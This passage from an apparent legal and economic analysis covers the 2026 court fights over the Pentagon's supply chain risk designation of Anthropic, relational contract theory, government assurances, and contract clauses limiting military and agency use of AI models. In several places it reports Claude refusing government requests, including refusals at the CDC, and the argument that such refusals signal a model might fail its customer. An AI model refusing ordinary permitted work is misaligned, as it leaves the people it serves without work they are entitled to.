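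The District Court then turned to Section 3252. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, and a vendor that states its terms openly is doing something else. In her view a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or by holding out for particular terms. She also found that officials had skipped required steps:

- Hegseth asserted that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any.
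- He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none explained which alternatives the Pentagon had considered.
- The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and not from the under secretary for intelligence.

Michael said a reorganization had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. But a negotiator who has spent months failing to get a concession is badly placed to judge whether the other side is dangerous.

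Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the measures. She found that the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had issued unlawful orders to stop using Anthropic's products. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also rejected one of its claims against five agencies, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

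### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the Section 4713 designation, in an opinion by Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao. The majority paid more attention to what Anthropic builds into the model than to what it can do to a copy already in use. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution", whose principles include weighing helpfulness against harm. The majority also relied on Claude's earlier refusals of government requests and on the dispute over Claude's use in a live operation.

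On this evidence the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude, directly or through contractors, created a risk the statute covers. The argument is that if a vendor shapes its models around its own judgment of what they should do, and has just refused to defer to the customer's, its next model might fail the customer at a bad moment, even without a secret plot. The Pentagon does not have to prove that this will happen, because the statute is about risk.

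Every AI vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. Anthropic stood apart because it refused the contract term, but an open refusal is weak evidence of future tampering. The majority could reply that the refusal is still some evidence of what the vendor will want its next model to do, and that weighing such evidence is the Secretary's job. The majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

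On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a term it considered essential, not for favoring more regulation of AI. On notice, it held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. Anthropic received the notice on March 4. According to its brief, the formal determination did not arrive until March 19, and the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration took until June. Whether that was prompt and fair depends on whether the Pentagon really had to act at once, even though it had arranged to keep using Claude for up to six months.

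The court denied both of Anthropic's petitions, so the Section 4713 exclusion stayed in force.

### Where the two rulings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the statutes, because Congress wrote two different tests and the same facts can meet one but not the other. A court can hold that Anthropic is not "an adversary" under Section 3252 but is a "person" who might "manipulate" a model under Section 4713. Section 4713's urgency exception also gives the Pentagon a statutory basis for acting before it hears from the supplier, while Section 3252 does not mention notice.

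The cases also differed in scope. Lin considered the designation together with the social media posts, the civilian ban and the attempted ban on private business, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's own exclusion. The posts look more like a punishment, and the exclusion alone looks more like a purchasing decision. The appeals court also had the Pentagon's June decision before it, which came after Anthropic had a chance to respond.

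These differences don't fully explain why the courts reached different results. Both statutes have the same test of less intrusive measures, and according to Bot Mutiny the reasons for the Section 4713 finding came largely from a memorandum by Michael, as they did under Section 3252. Lin found no sign that anyone had considered a milder step, such as phasing Claude out with the help Amodei had offered, yet the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion that had to meet the same test.

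The courts disagreed most sharply about why Hegseth acted. He made both findings on March 3, after the same negotiations, and it is hard to see how he could have been retaliating for speech under one statute and responding only to a contract term under the other. The courts also disagreed about what notice the Constitution requires. That disagreement depends on whether there was an emergency. The urgency exception doesn't resolve it, because a statute that lets an agency delay a warning can't reduce what the Fifth Amendment requires.

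Neither court has to follow the other. The Ninth Circuit reviews the District Court's decisions, and only the Supreme Court could impose one answer on both courts. Lin's August judgment replaced the temporary order that the government appealed in April, so the Ninth Circuit could normally review her findings in full only on an appeal from the new judgment.

### The dissent, the critics and the defenders

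Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). Counting her vote, two of the four judges who have ruled on the merits of a designation sided with Anthropic and two with the Pentagon, though not all under the same statute.

Much of the criticism since then concerns the meaning of "supply chain risk". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though the legislative history showed that Congress had other threats in mind. He acknowledged that such history doesn't settle a case. It can still help here, because the dictionary meaning of "manipulate" ranges from sabotage to ordinary adjustment. Judges who put the text first would answer that Congress already had a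 law about adversaries when it chose "any person" in 2018, and that the change must mean something. But the change doesn't by itself mean that the law no longer requires bad intent.

*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, argued that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with more uncertainty. A contractor can screen its suppliers for links to hostile governments, but predicting which of them will refuse a term that an agency considers essential is much harder. A contractor that has built a product around such a supplier may have to rebuild it.

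Thayer and the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, defended the exclusion, arguing that a vendor's control over critical technology can endanger operations even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. This is true for military planning, since a commander who loses a tool mid-mission is no better off because the vendor acted on principle. The argument supports leaving Claude out of systems where the military can't tolerate any conditions. It gives less support to labeling the company a national security risk, which affects how other customers see it, or to banning subcontracts where the two prohibited uses would never come up.

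On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which the company argued that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The company also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the one in California.

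The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the judges and the direct conflict with another court make a rehearing more likely than usual.

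### Do these powers discourage vendors from speaking?

Anthropic's supporters say the harm extends to companies outside the dispute. Trade associations told the District Court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how the technology could go wrong. Engineers who see a model fail in testing may be the only people able to warn about it, and they might keep quiet if their employer could lose its government business as a result.

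The government replied that Anthropic had continued to speak freely, but the company did so under the protection of Lin's March order. Its experience is an even weaker guide to how smaller firms would respond. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits and withstand months of uncertainty, while a supplier with one large federal customer might give in at the first threat and never appear in a court record. The effect on vendors' speech is therefore hard to measure. The evidence so far is mostly statements by people and companies with an interest in the outcome, and nobody has shown how many vendors changed what they said.

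The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would protect a vendor that criticizes the government's AI policy but signs the contract anyway. It gives much less protection to a vendor that criticizes a clause and refuses it for the same reason, because the refusal itself can justify the exclusion. A company that objects on safety grounds makes nearly the same argument in public and in negotiations. Anthropic told the court that American firms now risk punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

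### What the rulings mean for bargaining

Both rulings leave an agency free to choose another vendor. An agency that thinks a usage policy is too restrictive can decline to buy the model, or end the contract and pay what it owes. It can do either without a national security finding.

It is unsettled what an agency may do beyond ending its own agreement with a vendor. The District Court's judgment rules out using a designation to punish a vendor's public criticism. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, if a vendor refuses a contract term, the agency can also remove it from the work of the agency's contractors. A vendor that sells mainly through partners, as Anthropic did, might lose far more from this than from the end of its direct agreement.

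Using the power can also hurt the agency, because AI companies with plenty of private customers may avoid government contracts if a failed negotiation can end in a security designation. An agency with a real security concern would find its decision easier to defend if someone other than its negotiator assessed the risk, if it recorded the milder steps it had considered, and if it told the vendor before it told the public. The Pentagon did none of these things before Hegseth's post, and it has since had to defend the designation in two courts.

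If the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the September judgment during the rehearing. Until then, a vendor that refuses an any-lawful-use clause in a Pentagon contract risks losing its Pentagon subcontracts as well as the contract it was negotiating.

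## Why informal assurances fail under pressure

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to believe that it would use Claude lawfully, and Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to believe that it would not interfere with operations. Much of what they offered each other was informal assurance, meaning promises about use or service that people make in meetings, emails or public statements but never write into the contract. Businesses routinely rely on such promises and mostly keep them. Economists can explain fairly precisely when these promises become unsafe to rely on, and American law makes them even weaker when one party is the government.

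### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

No contract covers everything. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, started from the fact that people cannot foresee every situation and cannot describe some of the ones they do foresee in terms a judge could check. Even a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and its main union had important gaps, which the two sides covered with informal agreements (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*). Hart argued that when a contract does not cover a situation, whoever controls the asset decides what happens. For an AI model, that is often whoever runs the computers.

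Gaps in an agreement matter more once one party depends on the other. Oliver Williamson described how a buyer with several possible suppliers before signing can end up with only one in practice. An agency trains its staff on a model, gets it through security review and builds software around it, and most of that work would be of little use with another vendor. Suppose switching would cost the agency $20 million. The vendor could demand a new condition or a higher price, and the agency would be better off accepting anything that cost it less than $20 million. Economists call this hold-up. A government customer can do the same to a vendor that has built a special version of its model for that customer alone.

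The Pentagon came to see its dependence on Claude as a risk. Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized for classified settings, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said on a podcast that he had suddenly wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a task during a fight. According to Fortune (2026), he took the worry to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the leadership realized it was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

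Anthropic does not seem to have used the Pentagon's dependence to raise its price, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. But a customer can fear exploitation long before a supplier attempts it, and the supplier's assurances do little to calm that fear, because a supplier planning to exploit the customer would give the same assurances.

### When an unwritten promise holds

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy study relational contracts, informal agreements that no court enforces and that last because the parties want to keep dealing with each other. In their model, the same two parties trade repeatedly. If one breaks a promise, the other never relies on its word again, and both fall back on the best arrangement available without trust. Each party therefore compares what it would gain today by breaking the promise with what it would lose later.

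Let V be the value per period of keeping the relationship, over and above the best fallback. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on the next period compared with this one. The losses begin next period and continue, so they add up to dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which equals d/(1 − d) times V. The promise holds only if

one-time gain from breaking it ≤ d/(1 − d) × V

Baker and colleagues write the condition with an interest rate r instead of d, but 1/r and d/(1 − d) are the same quantity.

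Suppose an agency has promised a vendor, outside the contract, to keep a model away from domestic surveillance. The relationship is worth V = $10 million a year to the agency, which values each year at d = 0.95 times the year before. Breaking the promise would lose the agency 19 times V, or $190 million, so it will keep its word unless it would gain more than that by breaking it. If the officials involved may soon leave and care less about later years, d might be 0.8, which lowers the limit to $40 million. If rival vendors could do nearly the same job, V might fall to $3 million, and the limit would be $57 million even with d at 0.95. The last column of the table adds a $50 million penalty for breaking the promise.

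| Situation | V | d | Largest temptation the promise survives | With an enforceable penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable relationship | 10 | 0.95 | 190 | 240 |
| Officials may soon leave | 10 | 0.8 | 40 | 90 |
| Rival vendors exist | 3 | 0.95 | 57 | 107 |
| Both | 3 | 0.8 | 12 | 62 |

A limit on an agency has to hold against the largest temptation the agency might face, and temptations are largest in emergencies. An agency that has kept a promise through two quiet years has shown that it resists small temptations. In a war, it may have much more to gain from breaking the promise, just as its officials stop thinking about next year's contract. A good record in ordinary times is therefore weak evidence of how the agency will act in a crisis.

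Michael said he wanted several AI companies on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy", Fortune reported. Having several vendors is sensible protection against hold-up by any one vendor, but it also means the Pentagon loses less if it breaks a promise to one of them. Each vendor therefore has more reason to want the promise in writing.

Baker and colleagues add up the two parties' temptations and compare the total with the value of the whole relationship. They can do this because, in their model, a fixed payment at the start can shift value toward whichever party is more tempted to cheat. Agencies have little freedom to make such payments, and without them each party's share of the value must exceed its own temptation. If the vendor gets 8 of the 10 and the agency gets 2, the agency's promise holds only against temptations up to 38, even though the relationship is worth as much as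 before.

The model also assumes that both parties can see whether a promise was kept, even if neither could prove it in court. This is often not true for AI. Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. If a vendor has a one-in-five chance of detecting a breach, the expected loss in the stable case falls from 190 to about 38.

Baker and colleagues' main finding is that ownership of the asset changes how tempted each party is to break a promise. In their model, a buyer that owns the asset can take what it produces and refuse to pay the promised bonus, while a buyer that doesn't own it has to bargain. Similarly, an agency that holds its own copy of an AI model can keep using it after breaking a promise about how to use it, so the vendor needs more protection from the contract. When the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it can cut the agency off, so the agency needs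 the protection instead.

These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured V or d for an agency and its vendor. The model also leaves out honesty and professional pride, which are other reasons people keep promises. On the other hand, real punishments are often milder than a permanent loss of trust, and a party that expects to be forgiven has less reason to keep its word. White House officials were discussing a new AI model with Anthropic less than two months after the President ordered agencies to drop the company.

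### What an enforceable penalty changes

A written contract can add a penalty, F, for breaking the promise, and this penalty does not depend on goodwill. The promise then holds as long as the gain from breaking it is no more than F plus d/(1 − d) times V. A penalty of 50 raises this limit by about a quarter in the stable relationship, from 190 to 240, and more than doubles it when officials may soon leave, from 40 to 90. If the injured party has only an even chance of proving its case, the expected penalty is 25, and the limit rises by only that amount.

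Penalties can also do some harm. Baker and colleagues show that a good enough fallback can make an informal agreement impossible, because neither party loses much when trust ends. A detailed contract can improve the fallback. If it cuts V from 10 to 7, the limit in the stable relationship becomes 50 plus 133, or 183, slightly less than the 190 that the informal agreement supported alone. With d at 0.8, the same contract still raises the limit from 40 to 78. Long-standing partners who expect to work together for decades may therefore have reason to leave some things unwritten, but an agency whose leadership changes every few years usually does not.

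Even a court's penalty depends on someone choosing to obey the court. Watson writes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement". The US government normally pays the judgments against it, partly because firms would otherwise charge it more or refuse to work with it. Vendors more often have trouble getting a judgment in the first place.

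### Who can bind the government

A private company is usually bound by a promise from an executive who appeared to have the authority to make it, but the US government generally isn't bound by such promises from its officials. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a local committee acting for a government insurer had told Idaho farmers that the insurer would cover their whole wheat crop. Most of the crop was on land they had reseeded after winter wheat failed, and a published regulation excluded such land. Drought destroyed the crop, and the insurer refused to pay. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the insurer, holding that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, agreed that citizens should deal squarely with the government but objected to making this "a one-way street".

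Officials without contracting authority normally can't bind an agency, however senior they are. This rule protects public money from careless or corrupt officials, but it is hard on people who take an official at his word. An AI vendor normally can't hold the agency to a general's promise to respect its usage policy, or to a program manager's assurance that the agency will renew next year. The agency can later ratify an unauthorized commitment, but the vendor then depends on the agency's goodwill, which it was trying to avoid.

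An assurance from the right official can still lose its legal force when the parties sign a contract. Under the parol evidence rule, a court will not use earlier conversations, emails or drafts to contradict a written contract that the parties meant as their complete agreement. Many contracts include a clause stating that they are the complete agreement. For example, a contracting officer might write in January that the agency has no plans to run citizens' messages through a model, and in March both sides might sign a contract that allows all lawful uses. If the agency later lawfully runs those messages through the model, the January email would probably not help the vendor. Courts do consider earlier talks when they interpret ambiguous wording or decide whether there was fraud, so the email has some value. But a vendor that wants to rely on the assurance should have it written into the contract.

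The same rule protects agencies from vendors' informal promises. A salesperson might promise that a model will stay available for five years, while the signed license lets the vendor retire it on a few months' notice.

### When the government changes the rules

A written promise from an authorized official is much stronger than an informal assurance, but two doctrines limit how far the government's contracts can restrain it when it makes laws.

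The sovereign acts doctrine excuses the government as a contractor when its own public and general acts interfere with its performance. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man had bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, which agreed to ship it promptly. The government's Railroad Administration then banned freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his order arrived. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the ban applied to everybody and was unrelated to his contract. A private seller could have used the same ban as an excuse, and the Court did not want the government to be worse off merely because it had also imposed the ban.

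Under the unmistakability doctrine, a court will not read a contract as giving up the government's power to change the law unless its terms do so unmistakably. *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) tested this doctrine. In the 1980s, regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill toward their required capital. Congress ended the practice in 1989, which left many of the banks short of capital, and regulators seized two of the three that sued.

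Seven of the nine justices held the government liable. The lead opinion, by Justice David Souter, reasoned that the contracts did not need unmistakable wording because the banks wanted the government to pay for a risk it had agreed to bear, not to stop Congress from changing the law. Souter also rejected the sovereign acts defense, because a law aimed largely at the government's own contracts is not a public and general act. But he did not have a majority for all of this reasoning, which leaves some doubt about how courts will treat the next case.

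*Winstar* suggests how a vendor should frame a promise. An agency's pledge never to use a model for some kind of surveillance, whatever Congress later allows, looks like an attempt to limit the government's lawmaking power, and a court would be reluctant to read it that way. A court is more likely to enforce a clause that lets the vendor stop supplying new versions, or entitles it to a payment, if the rules on surveillance change, because the clause leaves Congress free to act and settles who bears the cost. The government would also find it harder to use the sovereign acts defense for a measure that names one company, as the President's order of February 2026 did.

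The government seldom needs either doctrine. If the contract allows termination for convenience, the agency can end it without owing the vendor the profit it expected from the remaining work. Courts can award money for a broken federal contract but generally do not order the agency to perform it. A vendor that objects to surveillance may also struggle to show how much money it lost as a result. The agency may therefore face almost no penalty for breaking even a written usage promise, unless the contract specifies one.

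### What "trust your military" was worth

In February 2026, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to accept all lawful uses, Michael described the Pentagon's alternative to the two bans. According to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its existing policies on autonomous weapons, and had invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. But it would not write the bans into the contract. Michael said the law and Pentagon policy already ruled out both uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Anthropic replied that the offer came with legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

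The assurance about obeying the law had value because it did not rest on goodwill alone. Officials who break a surveillance statute face courts, inspectors and Congress. But the assurance did not address Anthropic's concern about gaps in the law. According to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Amodei had pointed out in an email that US law permits some domestic surveillance.

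The assurance about autonomous weapons was weaker because it rested partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking a vendor or waiting for Congress. Acknowledging that a policy exists is also different from promising to keep following its original terms after it changes. The written acknowledgment added little or no penalty to the self-enforcement condition, so Anthropic would have depended on how much the Pentagon valued the relationship. That value was falling because other AI companies were ready to take Anthropic's place.

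Michael had a serious reason for refusing more. He said the military had to prepare for what China might do, and that the Pentagon would never tell a company in writing that it could not defend itself. This is the buyer's side of the incomplete contracts problem, since a ban that looks harmless today may later rule out the only defense against a new weapon. The Pentagon wanted to avoid the risk of gaps in a contract, so it asked Anthropic to accept the risk of gaps in the law instead.

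### What "we will not interfere" was worth

Anthropic's main assurance was that it did not meddle in operations. According to the August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Amodei wrote in a public statement on February 26 that the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The Pentagon did not need to rely on his statement for the copies already on its systems, because Anthropic had no technical means of interfering with them.

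Future models were different because the Pentagon could not watch Anthropic train them. According to Semafor, Michael said Boeing was welcome to use Claude to design commercial jets but not fighter jets, "because I don't trust what the outputs may be". If the government really feared secret tampering regardless of the contract, as its lawyers later argued, only evidence about the model itself could have addressed that fear, not an assurance or a written clause.

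Some of that evidence came from the Pentagon's own tests of each new Claude model, and the government offered the court nothing to show that those tests would miss a planted weakness. An agency that fears such a weakness could still reasonably ask for broader testing.

The two sides could not agree on what some of the assurances had been. In December 2025, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two versions of the reply. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defense. A spokesman called the first version "patently false"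 and said every draft of Anthropic's proposed contract language allowed such uses.

The drafts should have been better evidence than anyone's memory of the conversation. An exception for missile defense would have dealt with Michael's example, but it would not have settled the wider argument. In one of the emails The Next Web quoted, Michael rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons and called Anthropic's limits "just not workable".

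Amodei's assurance about the military operation also failed. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the operation, and Albergotti reports that the Pentagon heard about the question from an alarmed executive at Palantir. Amodei said the company did not object, but Michael's memorandum still counted the episode against Anthropic. By then the Pentagon no longer believed what Anthropic said about its own intentions, and another assurance was unlikely to change that.

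### Starlink in Ukraine

In an example from outside AI, Ukraine's military came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, before anyone had settled the terms. When Russia invaded in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for help, and SpaceX switched the service on within hours. SpaceX donated part of the equipment and service, and governments and other donors paid for much of the rest. Ukrainian forces were soon using Starlink to communicate at the front and to fly drones.

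By September 2022, SpaceX had told the Pentagon that it could not keep funding Starlink service in Ukraine indefinitely and had asked the department to take over the bill. Musk put the cost at nearly $20 million a month. When the request became public in October, he first defended it, then announced that SpaceX would keep paying. A donor spends more money every month it continues a service, so its promise to continue depends mainly on its concern for its reputation and its belief in the cause.

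Ukraine and SpaceX also disagreed about how Starlink could be used, and Ukraine had built its tactics around the service while SpaceX was still deciding what it was for. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

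In June 2023 the Pentagon said it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. The contract gave SpaceX a paying customer and the Pentagon enforceable terms, which it did not publish. Ukraine gained less certainty than either of them because it was not a party to the contract. In March 2025, after renewed worry that Ukraine might lose access, Musk gave another informal assurance, posting that Starlink would never turn off its terminals there.

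SpaceX kept most of the service running through the first year of the war, so the early assurances had real value. They were more reliable about whether Ukraine would have the service than about where and how it could use it. SpaceX runs its network day to day and can change coverage immediately, so Starlink is a better comparison for AI models that run on a vendor's servers than for fixed copies like the Pentagon's version of Claude.

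### When handshake deals work

Many business relationships do well without anyone consulting the contract. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay showed this in a 1963 study based on interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin. Firms often traded on printed forms whose terms contradicted each other, so they may not have had an enforceable contract. When something went wrong, they usually worked it out by telephone. One businessman told him that you don't read legal clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again". Baker and colleagues cite Macaulay as an early observer of the kind of relationship they model.

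The firms Macaulay studied could safely rely on informal promises because they expected to deal with each other for years, and employees at several levels knew their counterparts personally. Buyers could judge the quality of the goods, and a firm that behaved badly could lose its reputation with other customers. A typical dispute, such as a late delivery or a canceled order, was small compared with the business still to come. Firms took more care over contracts when a deal was complicated or a failure could do serious damage.

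Agencies and AI vendors sometimes meet these conditions. Anthropic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dealt with Claude's refusals at the agency, apparently without a formal claim. Users could see the refusals, both sides wanted them to stop, and neither had much to gain by being difficult. AI firms told Bowne they prefer flexible contracts, which suit problems of this kind because it would make little sense to involve lawyers in every minor model error.

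The argument over the two bans met few of these conditions. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model, rival vendors were available, and leaders on both sides had taken public positions that would be embarrassing to give up. The Pentagon thought lives might depend on the outcome, and Anthropic thought its founding purpose was at stake. Two managers could fix the refusals at a health agency by phone, but they would not have had the authority to settle the argument over the bans.

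## Contract clauses on permitted uses and safety conditions

A promise that has to hold through a war or a change of officials belongs in the contract, and its wording affects who gets to apply it. A contract can limit use in four main ways. It can allow any lawful use, tie the model's use to particular laws, prohibit specific uses, or let the vendor run its own safety controls. Many contracts combine these approaches.

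A hypothetical case helps to compare these clauses. A federal benefits agency suspects that some of its 500,000 claimants in one state have moved away. It buys a year of location records for six million phones, without names attached, from a data broker, and wants an AI model to work out which claimants usually sleep outside the state. The AI vendor objects, but the agency's lawyers say the search is legal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer's phone has been. The lawyers argue, as some real agencies have, that the ruling doesn't cover data that anyone can buy.

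The table assumes that the contract adds nothing else, such as a right to suspend service.

| Type of limit | Who interprets it first | Who can detect a breach | What happens meanwhile | The location search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | The agency's lawyers | The agency and its official overseers | The use continues | Goes ahead |
| Existing law | The agency's lawyers | The agency and its official overseers | The use continues | Goes ahead, unless the contract preserves an older, stricter law |
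| Named prohibition | Both sides, then the contracting officer | The agency, and the vendor if it hosts the model | The use usually continues | Depends on the wording |
| Vendor-run controls | The vendor | The vendor, as far as it may see the agency's data | The block stays in place | Stops, if the controls recognize it |

### Any lawful use

On January 9, 2026, in a six-page memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees Pentagon buying, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended on July 8. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Most of the memorandum is about speed, and Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving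 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model doesn't behave as people intend.

An illegal use would breach an any-lawful-use clause. But the agency's own lawyers first decide what is legal, and a judge reviews the question only if someone with a right to sue learns of the use. In the hypothetical case, the search goes ahead immediately. The vendor can file a claim, but under the FAR a contractor must normally keep performing until the claim is decided. A person who loses her benefits could also sue, but the letter stopping her payments might not mention her phone.

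The clause has advantages for an agency. A department that buys from five vendors can apply one standard instead of five usage policies, and its lawyers can draw on decades of court rulings about what a statute means. The clause also spares the vendor from having to police its customer.

The clause does little for safety, because the law often lets an agency use a tool for a job that the tool does badly. The model might wrongly flag a nurse who works night shifts as having moved away, and the clause would give the vendor no grounds to insist that a caseworker check each flag before payments stop.

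### Limits tied to existing law

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached an agreement on classified work on February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow the Pentagon to use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes" and name some of the laws and policies that apply. For instance, intelligence work that handles private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives.

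The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so its scope depends on what those rules require. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force and requires senior officials to review some weapons. It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so the clause may forbid less than it first appears to.

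A contract's reference to a law can mean the law as it stood at signing or as later amended. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so its limits would stay in place even if those laws or policies changed. The published excerpts support this only in part. They give a date for Directive 3000.09 (January 25, 2023) but not for the surveillance laws, and "applicable law" more naturally means whatever law applies when the Pentagon uses the model. Parties who want the contract to keep using one version of a law should specify its date and attach the text.

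A clause that fixes the applicable law as of a certain date matters only if the rules later loosen, because an agency has to obey a stricter law whatever its contract allows. Executive orders and Pentagon directives are much easier to loosen than statutes. In his January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum's aims and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not found in statute. A vendor that relies on a Pentagon directive therefore has more reason to insist on such a clause than one that relies on a statute.

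Freezing the rules also has drawbacks. The agency's lawyers must keep an old rulebook alongside the current one, and the two sides may disagree over whether a later court ruling changes what the old text meant. *Winstar* suggests that such a clause would be easier to defend legally if it only limited what the license covers.

Neither version helps the vendor in the invented case if the agency's lawyers are right. A frozen clause preserves the protections that existed at signing, but it can't add one that Congress never passed. OpenAI's original wording had this problem. It barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", but a government lawyer could argue that records anyone can buy are not private, or that legally permitted monitoring is not unconstrained.

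### Named prohibitions

Critics quickly raised the problem of legal surveillance. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original wording left legitimate questions unanswered, especially about new ways AI could enable such surveillance. On March 2 OpenAI published two additional clauses. One bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it.

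If the benefits agency's contract contained the same wording, the location search would be hard to defend. The agency could argue that checking an address is not surveillance, and that data from millions of other people's phones is included only incidentally. It could also argue that because OpenAI's first clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal. But agencies often buy such data legally, so on that reading there would have been little point in mentioning it in the clause. The vendor has the better argument, though its position would have been safer without the opening phrase.

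A ban on "mass surveillance" with no definition would be harder to apply. The vendor could argue that six million phones are plainly enough to count as "mass", and the agency could answer that it is investigating only a few thousand claimants. If the wording is truly ambiguous, a court may, as a last resort, interpret it against the party that wrote it, which for a usage policy is the vendor. A careful clause would therefore define the activity and give examples of prohibited and permitted uses.

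A specific prohibition gives the vendor a definite term to enforce, but the vendor still has to learn of a breach. If the model runs on government computers, the vendor may hear about the breach only from a newspaper or a worried employee. When the vendor complains, the agency's own contracting officer makes the first formal ruling, and the disputed use usually continues in the meantime. A prohibition can also miss uses that nobody thought of. For example, a ban on tracking people by phone might not cover identifying them from the way they walk.

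OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) quoted a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that said the same. Neither of the new clauses includes this assurance. If it is not a term of the contract, it has the weaknesses of any informal assurance. A clause naming the excluded agencies would protect the company better.

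### Controls the vendor runs

OpenAI relies on its own controls as well as the Pentagon's promises. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other safeguards around the model. The models run only in the cloud, where the company can operate and update classifiers, programs that flag requests and responses that appear to break a rule. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company argues that these arrangements make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were.

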